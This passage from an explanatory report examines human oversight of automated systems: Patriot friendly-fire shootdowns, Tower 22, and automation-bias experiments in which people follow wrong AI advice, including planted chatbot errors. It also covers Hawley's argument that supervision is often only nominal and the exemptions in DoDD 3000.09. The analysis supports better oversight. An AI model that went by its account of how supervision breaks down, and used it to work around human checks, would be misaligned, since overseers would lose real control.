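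The pandemic never came, but about 45 million people had received the vaccine by mid-December, when the government suspended the campaign. Some of them had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimates the added risk at about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 450 cases in total.

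People made every decision in the 1976 campaign, so it is not evidence about machines. The laboratories identified the virus correctly, but people wrongly predicted what it would do, as happened with the Soviet training missiles of March 1980. An AI system could make the same mistake even after identifying a virus correctly, because so few new outbreaks lead to pandemics that it would have few examples to learn from.

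Ford's government could have manufactured the vaccine and stored it until a second outbreak appeared. If the doses were never needed, it would have wasted some money, but injections can't be undone. Officials had a serious reason not to wait, since flu can spread across a country faster than clinics can vaccinate people, and a repeat of 1918 would have made the delay look reckless. But by October they had seven months of evidence that this virus was not spreading, and they went ahead with the plan anyway.

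Faster vaccine design and manufacturing could make it easier to wait. In 1976 production took months, so the government had to order doses before it knew whether it would need them. A country that could produce a vaccine in a few weeks could hold off until the disease had begun to spread, if it could also deliver the doses quickly.

Speed does not help to find rare side effects. A trial would have to vaccinate about 300,000 people to have a 95% chance of including one case of a side effect that affects one in 100,000. A staged rollout could reveal one while most people were still unvaccinated, but Guillain-Barré syndrome can take several weeks to appear. If an epidemic is doubling every three days, a six-week pause allows 14 doublings, or about 16,000 times as many infections, so officials would have to vaccinate without knowing about the risk. In the autumn of 1976, with no epidemic under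 way, officials had time to start with a few hundred thousand volunteers and watch for side effects.

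## Which forms of human control reduced these failures

Most of the organisations in these cases had safeguards or adopted them afterwards, such as checking a second sensor or leaving the decision to fire to someone more senior. Nobody has run a controlled trial of these safeguards on a defensive system in use, and serious accidents are too rare for a simple before-and-after comparison.

Suppose an army shoots down two of its own aircraft in one war, adds a safeguard, and shoots down none in a second war. If the safeguard did nothing, chance alone decided which war each loss fell in. If the second war was k times as long as the first:

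chance that both losses fell in the first war = (1 ÷ (1 + k))²

For two wars of equal length, the chance is one in four. The second war would have to be about three and a half times as long as the first to bring the chance below 5%. These figures understate the chance, because organisations usually add safeguards after an unusually bad period, and the next period tends to be better with or without them.

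Better evidence comes from experiments, calculations, and cases in which a safeguard visibly stopped an error. The table lists the safeguards roughly from best supported to least supported.

| Safeguard | Where organisations tried it | What followed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent confirmation | US nuclear warning posts, 1979–80 | Officers dismissed false attacks within minutes | Extra sensors and data lines, some delay |
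| Reversible actions | US bomber crews, June 1980 | Crews started their engines on two false warnings, then switched them off | Repeated false starts |
| Staged release | CrowdStrike, at first only for new sensor versions | The 2024 outage came from content that skipped the stages | Hours of exposure to new attacks |
| Training with surprises | US Army, after 2003 | Crews learned to question Patriot, but similar errors recurred in tests | Training time, longer postings |
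| Authority moved up the chain | Patriot in Iraq, April 2003 | No more friendly fire, but no more launches either | Almost no defence against ballistic missiles |
| Approval instead of veto | Vincennes, Gettysburg, the Tor near Tehran | People approved the wrong shots | Seconds or minutes per target |
| Clearer displays | NORAD, after 1980 | Staff could see what other posts received, but false events continued | New equipment |
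| Safe flight corridors | The Gulf in 1988 | Iran Air 655 was inside one | Longer routes, which an enemy can learn |

Independent confirmation comes first because the evidence for it includes both cases where it worked and cases where confirmation failed because it wasn't independent. It worked for the American warning officers, who could look at the sensors' own data. Confirmation failed near Karbala, where the second Patriot battery shared the first one's weaknesses, and in the Gulf, where the task force commander had only the cruiser's own identification of Iran Air 655.

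Staged release has the shortest track record of these controls but the strongest numerical case, since testing the update on ten machines would almost certainly have exposed CrowdStrike's fault. It does not work for the decision to fire, because a battery cannot try a launch on a small scale first, but an army can still send new software to one battery before the others.

Air corridors and displays rank last because there is little evidence about them, and they may work better than their rank suggests. A corridor helps only if the crew or the software takes into account that an aircraft is in it, and the Vincennes crew had been told that an attacker might use one as cover. Closing the airspace, as Iran could have done around Tehran, is more reliable.

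### Approval without new information

A person chose to fire in four of the five shootdowns that the earlier sections describe in detail, all but that of Nathan White's F/A-18. This does not show that approval is more dangerous than automatic fire, because crews use automatic modes less often and correct refusals rarely become public. On the night White was shot down, Alpha battery's officers refused a shot, but only after examining the flight data. The people who approved fire in the other four cases did not examine the data or could not do so in time.

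Moving the decision to a higher headquarters has the same limit. It helps if headquarters knows something the crew does not, such as which airliners have just taken off, and if the link between them works. The coordination centre in Tehran had information the crew lacked, but the link failed. The Air Force's ban in Iraq on firing without permission was never really tested.

### Experiments on automation bias

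Laboratory experiments can measure how much a machine's advice changes a person's judgement, because researchers can plant errors and count the responses. In the classic experiment, reported in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 80 students perform a simulated flight task that included watching a set of gauges. Some had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid was usually right, but the students knew that the gauges always were.

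When the aid failed to announce an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, against 97% for those working without it. Missing an event this way is an error of omission, and probably the error that matters most on a quiet watch. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed the bad advice about 65% of the time. The Patriot crews made this kind of error, called an error of commission.

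*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a task closer to air defence, which was to identify aircraft with advice from either an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The study compared people who already differed in knowledge, so it does not prove that a short course makes users too trusting, but it is a reason to test whether one does.

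More recent experiments have used chatbots. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. For half of them, the chatbot's recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, while doctors who saw only correct recommendations scored 84.9%. The errors therefore misled doctors despite their training, but the trial had no untrained group to show whether the course helped.

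Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments with 1,372 people, who answered reasoning questions with an AI assistant that was sometimes secretly wrong. In the first, correct advice raised accuracy by 25 percentage points over working alone, and wrong advice lowered it by 15. If those effects held at every level of reliability, an assistant would improve the average score as soon as it was right more than 37.5% of the time:

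25 × r > 15 × (1 − r), so r > 0.375

An organisation that looked only at average scores would therefore approve a very poor assistant. The average is a reasonable guide where mistakes are easy to correct, but a missile crew needs to know how people perform when the machine is wrong.

### What made people check

Holding people accountable has produced some of the best results. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer errors of both kinds when they expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Shaw and Nave paid people for correct answers and gave them immediate feedback. The participants did better, but wrong advice still lowered their accuracy.

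*Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), by the same three researchers with Rosenblatt, reports that teaching people about automation bias reduced errors of commission (following the machine when it was wrong) but not errors of omission (missing what the machine missed). It also reports that pairs were as likely as individuals to make either kind of error. This result is discouraging for any rule requiring a second operator to agree, unless the second operator looks at something different.

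Letting people experience failures may work better than warning them. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), 24 people ran a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen it give wrong diagnoses in training later checked its advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. The group was small, but the result fits the Army's decision to add the 2003 incidents to its Patriot scenarios.

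Explaining an AI system's recommendations has helped less than advocates hoped. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs that interrupted people, for example by making them decide for themselves before they saw the advice. These designs reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but the 199 participants liked the most effective ones least.

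Deciding first takes time, so it suits a reviewer of DNA orders or software patches much better than a crew facing a ballistic missile. None of these experiments put anyone's life at risk, and most used students or members of the public. They are good evidence that the bias exists and that some measures change it, but the percentages would not be the same for a trained crew under attack.

### Hawley's case against the human supervisor

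Hawley concludes from 35 years with Patriot that it is unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. Hawley argues that automation takes over the routine work, so operators get less practice and lose touch with what the system is doing. When something abnormal happens, they notice it late and need time to work out the situation. The rare cases that need a person are also the hardest to rehearse, because routine work and most simulator sessions do not include them. Operators therefore need more expertise as automation increases, although organisations often expect them to need less.

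In Hawley's view, an untrained crew adds so little that the army is left with "a de facto fully automated system". For about twenty years, American air defences had been required to have "positive human control", but nobody had clearly defined the term. Developers and users would say they met the requirement even when they had little more than "a warm body" at the console. Hawley uses the psychologist Donald Norman's phrase "dangerous middle ground" for systems that are too unreliable to leave alone and too automated for people to supervise well.

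Hawley recommends changes to training and testing, without concluding that armies should give such systems up. Crews should learn from experience when to trust a system and when to look harder, and their training should consist of tough cases instead of drills. Developers should test prototypes with skilled operators while the design can still change. Hawley's models are organisations such as air traffic control centres and nuclear submarines, which stay wary during long periods without accidents. Hawley admits that this wariness is hard to sustain, and that some of these organisations had to build subcultures at odds with the rest of their service.

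Adding officers can make it possible to approve every shot against a large number of slow drones, but not against missiles that arrive within seconds. Hawley largely accepts the usual argument that a mass attack leaves no time for approval, and adds that operators who distrust the automation and hold it back can also cause a defence to fail. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a policy paper on military AI, counts about 5,300 Russian attack drones and 222 cruise and ballistic missiles fired at Ukrainian cities in October 2025. Suppose 100 drones approach one city within ten minutes, and checking each takes 15 seconds. One officer could approve only 40 shots, but three could approve 120. A propeller drone flying at 50 metres a second takes 15 minutes to cover 45 kilometres, so there is time to share the work. Extra officers make no difference against a ballistic missile that leaves the crew five seconds.

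Large numbers of targets can therefore be handled by adding staff, but the speed of a target is a real reason to remove human approval. A commander can limit the risk by allowing automatic fire only at fast missiles and only during an attack. Patriot crews in 2003 had a version of this restriction, but it failed because of a false track. The restriction depends on correct classification, so a track should have to pass a further check before the software can fire, such as a comparison of its speed with that of a ballistic missile.

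### Friendly fire without an automated battery

Automated defences should be compared with people using other weapons, and people also shoot at their own side. In April 1994, the pilots of two US F-15 fighters flew past two US Army Black Hawks over northern Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi helicopters and shot both down, killing 26 people. The pilots had checked their targets by eye, as critics of automated fire often recommend.

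The cause of the 2026 losses is less clear. Three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait on 1 March, and all six crew members ejected safely. US Central Command blamed "Kuwaiti air defences", which could mean a fighter or a missile battery. AVweb reported that suspicion had since moved from ground-based weapons to a single Kuwaiti F/A-18. Binnie (2026) calls that claim uncorroborated in *Iran conflict 2026*. Binnie also reports an interview on Iranian state television in which three masked pilots, who had an obvious interest in taking the credit, said that their low-level raid on an American camp had confused the Kuwaitis.

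Central Command has said even less about the F-16 lost near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December. Slayton (2026) notes in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* that it is unclear whether anything hit the jet. The command blamed another American aircraft but did not name its type, so that aircraft may not have been a fighter. The incident followed several Iranian drone and missile launches at ships and American forces.

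If the early reports are right, fighter crews caused more American friendly-fire losses in this war than Patriot is known to have caused, so replacing an automatic launch with a pilot's judgement would not remove the risk. The pilot may have the same failed IFF, the same expectation of an attack and very little more time. The losses would not show that Patriot is safer per shot, because nobody has published how often either fired or how many friendly aircraft each could have hit.

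### Tower 22 and the cost of holding fire

Asking a crew to wait before firing can let a real attack through. The first reports made the drone attack on Tower 22, a small base in Jordan, look like a clear example. The attack killed three American soldiers on 28 January 2024. *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly* (Baldor and Madhani, 2024) quoted officials who said that nobody had tried to shoot the drone down because a US drone was returning at the same time.

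Later findings did not support this. Within about a week, Horton, Nakashima and Oakford reported in *Drone that killed U.S. troops in Jordan probably went undetected* that, according to an initial assessment, the drone had flown too low for the defenders to notice. The base also had no weapon that could shoot it down. The Army's full inquiry, which The Washington Post (2025) obtained in heavily redacted form, found instead that the radar had shown an unknown object four minutes before the explosion, but the crew was watching the American drone land and had its powerful surveillance camera pointed the same way. Crew members remembered two objects that they had judged to be birds or too far away to matter.

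The crew held fire because it failed to examine a track, which is nearer to an error of omission, and not because it took the attacker for a friend. The inquiry listed reasons that Hawley would recognise: exhaustion on a 12-hour night shift, inadequate drills, and an enlisted leader in charge whose crew did not feel free to make important decisions. The radar could not tell a drone from other objects. Four months earlier, the Army's regional headquarters had turned down the base's requests for a better radar and for a system that could shoot drones down. After the attack, the Army cut the night shift to eight hours, assigned more leaders to the base and added training.

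A warning would have helped even without a weapon. More than 70 people were wounded, and most of the 350 troops were asleep in their quarters. Software could have sounded the take-cover alarm without human approval for any unidentified object heading for the base, because people can go back to bed after a false alarm. In a ten-minute false alarm, the base would lose about 58 hours of sleep in total. That is acceptable once a month, but if birds set off the alarm several times a night, the troops would soon stop getting up.

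Such an alarm would not have helped at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait, where an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers in March 2026. An Army report found that neither radar nor any other defence had detected the drone, according to *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (Brook, Bynum and colleagues, 2026). Some soldiers stationed there dispute the report's conclusion that the Army did everything it could to protect them.

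The case of USS Stark is a closer example of the harm restraint can do. Its crew tracked the Iraqi jet but did not treat it as a threat, and nobody had set the ship's Phalanx gun to fire automatically. Neutral aircraft were common in those waters and attacks on American vessels almost unknown, so leaving the gun permanently in automatic mode would also have been dangerous.

### Directive 3000.09 and its exemption for defences

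American policy gives weapons like Phalanx and Patriot special treatment. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human in the loop. Just Security notes that this standard has no agreed definition, and that American diplomats said in 2016 that it was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the situation.

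The directive's strongest check is a review by senior officials, including the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins and again before the military fields it. Several kinds of weapon are exempt, including operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against very fast or very numerous attacks, provided that they select objects and not people as targets. The 2023 revision extended the exemption to weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that this change made it easier to develop an armed robot.

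The exemption covers the kind of system that shot down White's F/A-18. Patriot's automatic mode targeted missiles, which are objects, and the software had labelled the track as a missile. The condition about targets concerns what a weapon is meant to hit, so it does not protect the people in an aircraft that the weapon misidentifies.

A system whose crew will have no time to correct it needs more scrutiny before it is used. There is time for this, because the senior review takes place years before the first shot, while the shortage of time that justifies automatic fire lasts only seconds. Supporters of the exemption can point out that these are familiar weapons that protect people under attack, and that a slow review could leave a base undefended. Tower 22 shows that such delays can matter, although the delay there happened because a headquarters was short of equipment, not because of a review.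 A shorter review for proven designs, with a new one when the software or the airspace changes, would address much of the concern about delay.

Weapons exempt from senior review must still meet the directive's other requirements. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) lists realistic testing, training that explains what the system can and cannot do, and controls that trained operators can readily understand. In principle, these requirements address most of what went wrong with Patriot. Hawley's experience with "positive human control" suggests that much depends on who checks compliance, and the senior review is when someone outside the programme would check it.

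On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* gave the deadline as early September. Senator Ruben Gallego's office quotes the memorandum's instruction to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and Gallego warned that a hurried revision could cut testing and weaken human judgement over the use of force. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to include software that chooses targets for other weapons, which would bring battle-management systems under the same rules. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text by early December, so it is not known whether it will keep, narrow or widen the exemption for supervised defences.
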